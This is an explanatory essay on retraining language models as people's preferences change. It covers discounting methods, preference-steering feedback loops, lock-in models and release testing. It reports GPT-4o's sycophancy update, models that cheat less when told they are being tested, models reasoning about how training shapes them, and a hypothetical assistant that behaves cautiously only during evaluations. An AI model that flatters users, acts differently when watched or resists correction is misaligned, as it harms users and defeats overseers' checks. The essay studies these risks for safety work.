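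The judge can also leave traces in the model. In one published example, a retrained model discussing civil disobedience mentions disruption to public order and adds "(S15)", the internal number of that harm in the rules, which a user would not understand. The model probably learned this from corrections written by a language model that had been given the rules. Sen Sharma and colleagues used such corrections without having people check them.

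### Dates and rules compared

To use non-stationary DPO, a developer must know when people made each judgment and roughly how fast preferences are changing. TRACE requires the developer to know the new rule.

| | Non-stationary DPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that a judgment is outdated | Its age | A conflict with the new rules |
| New human judgments | Essential | Not required |
| Old comparisons | Required, with dates | Required, without dates |
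| Changes it can miss | Those too recent to appear in much data | Those that nobody has written down |

Either method could handle the decline of accent jokes. If nobody at the company has noticed the decline but annotators keep comparing jokes, their recent choices reflect the new taste, and discounting older choices lets the model learn it. If the company has noticed and written a rule, TRACE can apply it to every old joke without waiting for new comparisons.

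TRACE works much less well for changes in degree. Its judge can only label an answer compliant or non-compliant, and a pair stays unchanged whenever the previously preferred answer complies. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that when both answers comply, the new rules give no reason to prefer either one. Suppose people come to prefer short answers but don't object to long ones. No sensible rule would forbid long answers, so TRACE would keep the old pairs that favour them, and its KL penalty would help preserve the outdated preference. Such changes are probably common, because people change which acceptable answer they prefer more often than they decide that an answer is unacceptable.

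Neither method removes the old preference from the reference policy. Son and colleagues applied their discount only to the DPO loss. They had already trained the reference model on the preferred answers from every period, without discounting the old ones. TRACE uses the previously aligned model as its reference, and that model contains the old preferences by design.

The DPO loss measures progress from the reference policy, which here is the old model. Suppose the old model gives A 1,000 times the probability of B, and TRACE reverses the pair with β = 0.3, the value in its published code. By the time the two answers are equally likely, the margin is 0.3 × ln(1,000), or about 2.1, and the gradient has fallen to less than a quarter of its initial size. The gradient therefore shrinks as if the new preference were mostly learned, before the model favours B. This may partly explain why about 30%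 of TRACE's answers still broke the new rules, and it fits the finding that values from supervised fine-tuning can resist later preference training.

### Where discounting fails

A judgment's age is a poor guide to whether it still holds. Suppose that a developer collected a few hundred comparisons about biological weapons in period 20, and collected no more because the answers were so clear. With γ = 0.95, each comparison has a weight of 0.95^80, or about 0.017, by period 100, so it takes about 60 of them to equal one new comparison about the tone of an email.

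These low weights wouldn't matter at the exact optimum, because no newer comparisons contradict the old ones and scaling them all equally doesn't change the best answer. But real training takes a limited number of steps, and comparisons with tiny weights contribute tiny gradients. The model may learn little from them, and larger updates on other subjects can undo what it does learn.

The helpfulness and safety test shows the danger. Son and colleagues treated helpfulness as the outdated preference and scored the model only on the safety labels that replaced it, although a developer would want both. If the same data had arrived in the opposite order, discounting would have weakened the safety preference just as effectively, and this would have counted as a success on the test.

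Preferences usually change only in part. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who once wanted concise answers and now wants detailed ones, but still wants them to be accurate. A method that discounts all preferences by age has to relearn that this user wants accuracy.

PEARL is designed to discount old evidence only where its predictions have failed. It is a model of about 100,000 parameters that predicts how a user will rate an answer and chooses among answers from several language models, which stay unchanged. It also tracks how much evidence supports its predictions for each combination of features. When a rating is further from the prediction than is usual for that user, PEARL lowers the evidence measure for the combination that produced the error, in proportion to the square of the error, and leaves the others unchanged. It then chooses uncertain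 options more often until its predictions improve.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 users and 21 language models, after artificially changing some users' preferences. PEARL beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. Models that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, below the 0.537 from choosing at random. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating.

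PEARL needs a rating for each answer it selects, which a developer training a language model on stored comparisons doesn't have. The developer could still adapt the idea by giving each subject its own discount factor. For example, preferences about tone might have a γ of 0.9, while those about safety limits might have a γ of 1 and so never fade. None of these experiments tried this, and the developer would have to decide in advance which preferences should last. TRACE handles this case more naturally, because under a rule against helping with weapons, the old comparisons keep their full weight regardless of age.

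Discounting can also make random variation look like a change in preferences. Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A in every one of 100 periods and that the developer collects ten comparisons in each. If all 1,000 comparisons count equally, the chance that B appears to be preferred is less than one in a thousand. The chance rises to about one in 40 with γ = 0.95, and to about one in five with γ = 0.76, the value that Son and colleagues' formula gives for a switch at period 81. A low β then turns even a small accidental majority into a strong preference in the finished model.

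A change of annotators would have a similar effect, and more data wouldn't correct it. If the developer hires people in another country for the latest round, discounting gives their views the most weight, as in the test that moved from US to German opinion. The newest judgments would also count most if tired or careless people made them, and fatigue or carelessness may explain some of the shifts that Keswani and colleagues observed. Before lowering γ, a developer could check for such causes by having some of the earlier annotators judge a sample of the old pairs again.

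## When the model changes the preferences it is trained on

The model itself can also shift annotators' choices. People who use an assistant every day may come to like the kind of answer it usually gives, and some of them may judge answers for the next version. When the developer trains that version on their new comparisons, it fits current preferences that the previous model helped to form. Over many rounds, this loop may follow people's values, steer them or keep them from changing.

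A model can steer people's preferences without anyone intending it. In a made-up example, 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Each round, the developer restarts from a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability and trains only on new comparisons, with β = 0.1. The first model gives A 88% of the time. People get used to what they see, and each round the share who prefer A moves 5% of the way towards the share of A among the model's answers. After one round 57% prefer A, and after ten rounds 72%.

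Every comparison in this example was new and honest, and each model was optimal for its batch. With β = 1, the model would give A 55% of the time and the share would not change. The model steers preferences here because training exaggerates a small majority and people partly adopt the exaggeration. Real people may tire of an answer they see too often, which would move the share in the opposite direction.

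### Whether models change people's opinions

The loop can only start if models change what people think, and there is good evidence that they can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with GPT-4o moved attitudes 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a static AI-written message did, which implies a total effect of about 10 points. In one of the studies, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

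Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to persuade, so these figures show what a model can do, not how far opinions shift in normal use. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment closer to normal use, in which people's views on policy issues shifted after they wrote with help from a model that favoured one side. They also cite a trial in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Many people would welcome that result, so a developer can't simply treat all influence as harm.

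*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI changed behaviour as well as attitudes, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A developer who surveyed only users' opinions could therefore miss a change in what they do. None of these experiments covers the second half of the loop, in which people whose views have changed supply the judgments used to train another model.

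### A decision problem in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical description of the whole loop. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a set of states of the world, a set of actions, and one fixed reward function. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has two main parts:

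- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- a separate reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state

An action can change the standard by which the person will judge later actions. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

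In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the system shows them to him, and returns to his natural views if it does nothing.

| Reward according to | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his natural views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

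Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by his preferences at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H, and always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but showing the theories earns more over three (100 against 30). A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore change Bob's preferences by showing him the theories, which he will object to at first and then approve of.

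The same numbers also describe a more appealing example. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired. She dislikes the nudging when tired but wants it once she has energy. Many people would accept the trainer's influence but reject influence that leads people to conspiracy theories, even though the two problems are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues infer that a problem's mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. Even with a perfect record of everyone's judgments, a developer would still have to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

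Adding up rewards across a person's different selves can even favor an action that none of those selves prefers. In another example, the uninfluenced self gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction, but over several steps the total is higher if the AI keeps the person influenced, because the influenced self scores both actions higher. Comparisons make this problem worse because they show only the gaps between scores, not whether the influenced self is better off.

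### Eight objectives and the influence they reward

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts with his natural views, and for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Derek's assistant can either motivate him to write poetry or leave him alone.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
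|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves who would have existed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
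| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how the person develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | That of one self the developer considers correct | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | That of every possible self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

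Real-time and final reward both favour making people easier to please. Final reward is more dangerous because it ignores their earlier objections. Even with a single step, it gives 100 for converting Bob and 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and ordinary RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that persuades the annotator can then earn as much as one that was good to begin with, which is one possible explanation for why training on people's approval can produce flattery.

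Initial reward can still favour influencing people, though it looks safer because their later opinions don't count and there seems to be nothing to gain from changing them. It is close to training a reward model once and then optimising long conversations against it. This protects Bob only if the developer collected his judgments before his conversion. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he returns to his natural views. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a version of value lock-in for a single person. Initial reward can also lead people away from the preferences it scores them by. It makes Derek a poet because he once wanted to be one, and keeps him one although he now rates every step at −10.

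Privileged reward works well if the developer picks the right self. Aiming for what people would want after careful thought is one such choice, and it requires the same judgment about which changes are legitimate. In Derek's case, a developer who treated his ambition as authoritative would make him miserable.

The other objectives limit influence at the cost of usefulness. The natural shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway, so it avoids holding people to their first opinions, but it doesn't reward the AI for helping them change in better ways. The constrained version doesn't let the AI alter the person's development at all, so Diana's trainer has to leave her inactive. Both require the developer to know how people would have changed without the AI, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to establish.

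The paper proposes ParetoUD, which permits only policies that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction, and picks one of these that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. This allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. But any one self can veto a policy. Although the conspiracy theorist that Bob might become objects to inaction, the natural Bob objects to everything else, so the AI has to do nothing. For the same reason, the trainer can't nudge Diana.

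RLHF usually uses a myopic reward, which scores each answer without regard to the rest of the conversation. A system that optimizes only its next reward gains nothing by converting Bob, because the benefit comes later. It may still use clickbait, which gets an immediate click even though it reduces trust over time.

Repeated retraining can also undo the protection, so retraining more often isn't automatically a safeguard. Carroll and colleagues consider a video site that doesn't plan ahead and simply picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Each time the developer retrains the predictor, it learns which videos led to long sessions under the previous version, and the next version shows more of them. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with accurate predictions and a stable audience, this process converges on the same policy as a system that plans the whole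 session in advance. If influencing viewers lengthens sessions, the site will end up influencing them. Real audiences change and predictions have errors, which may weaken the effect. Meta's repeated training of its AI characters to increase engagement has a similar structure.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues used hypothetical people and assumed that the AI knows their reward functions. Choosing an objective would probably not be easier if the AI knew less about them.

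### How an assistant can hold its user back

Lock-in can also happen when nothing rewards the AI for influencing anyone. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, it happens because an assistant with an outdated picture of its user keeps drawing the user back towards it. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in the current social environment. At each step,

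M(t+1) = M(t) + λ · (V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α · (M(t) − V(t)) + w · (E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

E(t+1) = E(t) + small random step (or, occasionally, a large shock)

λ is how fast the assistant updates, α is how strongly it influences the user, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that an assistant that acts more consistently on its picture of the user also has more influence.

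To find the long-run effect, leave out social influence and exploration and let E move at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M also move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind. By the first rule, M moves λ(V − M) per step, so V − M = v / λ. Putting this into the second rule gives

v = −α · v/λ + w · (E − V)

and therefore

E − V = v · (1 + α/λ) / w

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result from a continuous-time version of the rules. The table applies it with v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and α = 0.2.

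| Assistant's updating rate λ | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| No assistant | 0.10 | – |

A user with the slow assistant lags five times as far behind as a person with no assistant. Updating the assistant ten times as fast removes 90% of the extra lag. Even an assistant that copies the user's values at every step adds a little lag, because its copy is always one step old.

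Users may not notice that they have fallen behind the environment, E, because they can compare themselves with the assistant more easily. The distance between user and assistant is v/λ, however strong the influence. With λ = 0.05 it is 0.2, although the user is 0.5 behind the environment. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use the assistant with probability exp(−γ(V − M)²), where γ is normally 5, so this user would still use it 82% of the time. They call this a *trust trap*.

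Their simulations, most of which used 1,000 user-assistant pairs, restored social influence and exploration. Stronger influence lengthened recovery after a sudden shock and lowered users' final utility, a measure based on how close users and assistants were to E. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, but faster updating greatly reduced them. In a 150-step run with an extreme shock at step 30, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from E and kept using their assistants.

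Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away, although they describe the second group as trapped. With their default values for λ and w, the equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 89 steps when α = 0.5, compared with about every 32 when α = 0.1. The basic model therefore produces long delays rather than permanent lock-in after a single shock, but under continual change the user never catches up.

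The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that E exists and that moving towards it is good for people. The model also lets the assistant learn about E only through the user, so the assistant's influence can only slow people's movement towards E. This is why Tomašev and colleagues find that total error always rises with α. A real assistant might have information about a new medical guideline before its user does, and could speed up the user's learning.

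The model also describes personal assistants rather than periodic RLHF. In periodic RLHF, the closest equivalent of 1/λ is the average age of the judgments used to train the current version, so a developer who retrains every month but keeps years of old comparisons in the training data may still have a low λ.

Two extensions make the problem harder to fix by faster updating. In one, the assistant controls part of what users learn about the world. If a fraction φ of what they take to be E is really M, the lag becomes

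E − V = v · (1 + (α + φw)/λ) / (w · (1 − φ))

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the lag in the example rises from 0.14 to 0.30. Increasing λ cannot bring it below 0.20, which is twice the lag without an assistant, because users now get only half as much information from outside.

In the other extension, institutions follow people's values, so E moves partly towards the population's average. Tomašev and colleagues find that when assistants hold users back, the users in turn slow down the environment, which they call *double stagnation*. Suppose E moves 5% of the way towards the average at each step, in addition to its outside drift of 0.01. E's overall speed would be 0.0067 without assistants and 0.0029 with the slow assistant. The users' lag with the slow assistant would fall from 0.50 to 0.14, but only because society had slowed down. A researcher who measured only how well people fitted current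 norms would mistake this for an improvement.

### Lock-in across a population

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that the feedback loop between people and language models can entrench beliefs across a population. They define *lock-in* as a state in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. This is broader than value lock-in because the ideas may be false beliefs as well as old values.

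In one mathematical model, n users try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the risk of a disease. Each user makes noisy observations and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone, and users treat the report as independent evidence. But each report includes the user's earlier belief, so users count their own evidence twice. The next report includes the double-counted beliefs, so users become more confident without new information to justify it.

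The outcome depends on the number of users n, the weight a that the AI gives each user's belief, and the weight b that each user gives the AI's. If n · a · b is greater than 1, the population becomes certain of a false answer, because its inflated confidence outweighs new observations. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

Whether having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how the AI combines their beliefs. If it gave each of n users a weight of 1/n, as in an average, n · a · b would equal b, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's conclusion more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and sources of AI capability that don't depend on humans work against lock-in, but they leave open whether these would be enough to prevent it.

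Qiu and colleagues' simulation replaced people with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. Language models may also defer more easily than people do. The simulation illustrates how lock-in could happen, but it is weak evidence that people would behave the same way.

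Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, which has about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 people over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence that new versions reduced diversity was stronger, since the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could test. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed, although one showed the opposite for one of the changes. They then examined the most active 1% of users, adjusting for the individual, the date and other factors. All six estimates suggested that new versions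 reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

The range of concepts in people's messages could narrow without their values narrowing, for example if a new version is better at certain tasks and attracts more requests for them. The analysis also assumes that each version had learned from recent users, which outsiders can't check in detail. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The evidence is a reason to investigate the loop, but it doesn't establish that the loop has locked in anyone's values.

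### The limits of faster updating

Faster updating works well when an assistant pulls people back because its information about them is out of date. In the example from Tomašev and colleagues, it removed nearly all of the extra lag. They warn that very rapid adjustment could make the system oscillate, so they also suggest reducing the assistant's influence while the user is adapting. Both changes have to happen together, because if only the influence falls, the assistant's information stays out of date and it pulls the user back once its influence returns. The developer would also need to estimate how far each user is from E, which nobody can observe directly.

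Faster updating doesn't help if the model has already changed what people want. In the example with answers A and B, the developer used only fresh judgments, and the majority still grew from 55% to 72%. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. If a developer retrains the reward model after Bob's conversion, he may ask for more conspiracy theories. The new reward model would then be up to date but wrong by the standards Bob held before.

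Learning more strongly from users can even cause lock-in. In Qiu and colleagues' model, raising the weight on users' beliefs pushes the population towards the threshold, whereas in Tomašev and colleagues' model, a higher λ always reduces the lag. The results differ because the models treat outside evidence differently. Users in Tomašev and colleagues' model always give the environment the same weight w, while those in Qiu and colleagues' model become so confident that new observations hardly affect them. Updating quickly is therefore safe only while people keep learning from something other than the AI.

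The remaining problem calls for limits on the model's influence. Disclosure may help when someone has set out to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. But there may be no intent to disclose if the influence is a side effect of training. A higher β would weaken the steering in the example with answers A and B, but would also preserve more of any outdated preferences in the reference policy.

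Developers also need a way to separate changes that the model caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments and consider companies with their own chatbots well placed to run them. A company could give some users a new version later than others and compare how the two groups' judgments change. But both groups would already have used earlier versions, and people who have never used a chatbot become harder to find as chatbots spread.

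## Testing a model that keeps being retrained

Each round of training produces an untested model. Safety evaluations of earlier versions may not apply to it, because an update adjusts parameters shared by all prompts and can cause unintended changes in behaviour. The experiments on forgetting measured such changes in small models. An unintended change reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

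### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

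OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

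The formula for the optimal policy helps explain how harmless-looking changes can add up. In a made-up example, a frank answer has a reward 0.4 higher than a flattering one, the reference policy gives both the same probability, and β = 0.1. The trained model gives the frank answer 98% of the time. Suppose that three changes each lower the reward gap by 0.15. After any one of them, the model still gives the frank answer 92% of the time, which a tester might well accept. After all three, the flattering answer has the higher reward, and the model gives the frank answer 38% of the time.

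OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automatic tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas this model was harming people who had asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with the old version's, and people seemed to like the update.

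The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their feedback makes the model more flattering, and the same preference raises its score in the test. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem when the reward model used in training gave their policy higher scores than an independent one did.

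The best warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model for a long time before launch. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI followed the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

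OpenAI could withdraw the update because it runs the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall them, so it has to test the model before publishing. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks after launch because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

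Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only indirect or a matter of judgment and the A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to its staff's impressions, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but tests written after one failure will mostly catch that same failure. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests won't find everything.

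### Following recent approval

OpenAI had changed how much users' immediate reactions counted, and nothing in its accounts suggests that users' preferences had changed before the update. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

This is a problem for any scheme that equates alignment with fitting the latest judgments. A thumbs-up records how someone felt on reading one answer. The same person may think differently after a week of such answers, or after acting on one of them. Both reactions are current preferences, but the buttons measured only the first, so collecting the data more often would not have helped. An average can also look good while a small number of users are seriously harmed, such as people in a mental health crisis whose worst ideas the model encourages.

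OpenAI responded by planning to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably better, but a model that gradually changes what people want can also satisfy them in the long term.

OpenAI says that by April 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Agreeing too readily matters more in a conversation about leaving a spouse than in one about film plots. So tests can go out of date when people start using a model differently, even if the model and people's preferences stay the same. A developer who collects new comparisons to follow users' tastes should also use them to find out what users are now asking about.

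### Tests that find a fault, and tests that stop working

Developers sometimes release a model even after testing finds an unwanted change. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it found some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed them by changing the system prompt of its own chat service, and left changes to training for later models. This was quick, but companies that build on the model write their own system prompts and may not include the same instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports mixed results on harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias compared with the previous version.

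The same test result can also mean something different for a newer model if that model is better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators found that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures measure how often this happened but not how much it improved or worsened the model's behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving that out.

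A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Models worked on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
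| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update cut cheating by 46 percentage points in runs with the line but by only 23 points in runs without it, so testing only with the line would have made the improvement look twice as large. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Even so, a developer who reuses the same tests in every round can't assume that a better score means the same improvement in ordinary use.

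### When no fixed version exists

All these updates were discrete, as are the rounds of continual alignment, so a developer can test each version before anyone uses it. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that widely used models may one day learn continuously, and that many existing alignment and evaluation methods assume a model that doesn't change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) develops this into an argument about safety testing. In its hypothetical example, evaluators check that a programming assistant called CodeBot refuses to write malicious software, and the developer releases it. If CodeBot's parameters are frozen, the result stays valid until the next update. If its parameters instead change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions,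 after six months people are using a model that nobody evaluated.

The essay describes how repeated retraining could go wrong without an attack. CodeBot might learn about exploiting software from security researchers who discuss it for good reasons. It might also learn to refuse less. Most people who object to a refusal are legitimate users, and complying usually satisfies them, so a model that learns from their satisfaction will comply more often with everyone, including the few who mean harm. Or it might learn to recognise the style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during evaluations than elsewhere.

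CodeBot is hypothetical, and according to the essay, this kind of learning has not reached frontier models and may be fairly far off. There is better evidence for the separate steps in the scenario. Later training can weaken earlier safety training, user feedback made GPT-4o more agreeable, and newer Claude models are more affected by signs that they are being tested. But a developer ran the training in each case, so this evidence doesn't show how quickly a model that learns from users would drift, or whether ordinary safeguards would stop it.

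Drift would also be hard to reverse, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. Continuous testing could catch it early, but if the model also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests other measures, such as logging what a model learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour, and checking directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. This last check needs tools that can track those mechanisms as the model changes, and such tools aren't yet mature.

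Another suggestion is a *drift bound*, which requires a new evaluation once the model has moved more than a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. How well this works depends heavily on how the developer measures distance. Suppose the developer uses the average KL divergence over ordinary prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon. If the model goes from refusing 99.9% of these requests to refusing half, the average divergence rises by only about 0.0003. If it greets users in 60% of its answers instead of 50%, the divergence rises by about 0.02, some 70 times as much. A bound tight enough to catch the change in refusals would also require a new evaluation for the change in greetings. A developer would therefore need separate bounds for safety-related prompts, and would have to identify those prompts in advance.

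### How a model's goals might change in use

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), Owen Terry and co-authors describe three ways an AI agent's goals could change, which would be a deeper change than drift in an assistant's answers.

An agent that keeps learning at work will learn whatever its work rewards. A developer can remove training tasks that teach bad habits before release, but has much less control over what happens at a customer's company. Terry and co-authors compare this to people paid by the hour who become less honest about their hours. They also mention an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. The experiment shows that someone can set up a bad incentive, and the comparison suggests what might follow, but neither shows an agent's goals changing in real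 use.

An agent might also revise its goals by thinking about them. It could notice, for example, that being helpful and being harmless sometimes conflict, and decide to rank one above the other. Or it could come to treat its values as special cases of one simpler value, as some people do when they become utilitarians. Such a change could be an improvement or a disaster. A model without memory loses these conclusions when the conversation ends, whereas one that keeps learning could store them. This is the most speculative part of the analysis, and Terry and co-authors acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about whether agents will reflect on their goals at all.

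Goals could also spread between copies of a model that share a memory or updates. Some chatbot personas have already spread by persuading users to start them up in new chats and to post prompts that help others do the same. That spread depended on people passing the prompts along, and direct spread through shared memories remains a prediction.

Terry and co-authors add that safety training has so far had the advantage of coming last. If an agent keeps learning after release, what it learns may undo that training. The risk depends on the kind of learning. They worry most about unlimited, unreadable changes to the parameters. Plain-language notes with a limit on how much they can alter behaviour are much easier to inspect or delete. Learning after release could also help, because developers could quickly correct mistakes they see.

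They think companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public agents with unlimited, unreadable updates. A company might keep such an agent for its own use and release tested snapshots of it. The public would then get fixed versions again, while the company's own staff would be working with the untested one.

A model that reasons about how training will change it may be harder to correct with later training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found a model reasoning this way, and N8 Programs (2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*. The models seemed to mean well, but one with bad goals might reason the same way, and later training could then appear to correct it while leaving those goals in place.

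### How often to update

People's preferences may change while a model is being tested. But opinion usually changes so slowly that a delay of a couple of months makes very little difference, so a developer seldom has a reason to rush the tests.

Updating more often also makes it more likely that a fault will get past the tests. If each update has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 22% with 12 updates and about 65% with 52. Smaller updates may each be safer, so the real difference could be smaller. But a developer with a fixed testing budget would also have less to spend on testing each update.

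A round of retraining for changed preferences needs at least four checks before release.

| Check | What to test on | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | Old comparisons that people still agree with | A clear loss compared with earlier versions |
| New preferences | Recent comparisons left out of the training, with reversed preferences scored separately | The model still favours answers people have turned against |
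| General ability | Mathematics, programming, following instructions and similar tasks | A loss too large to be chance |
| Safety limits | Requests the model must refuse, and long conversations with vulnerable users | A rise in failures, however popular the new answers are |

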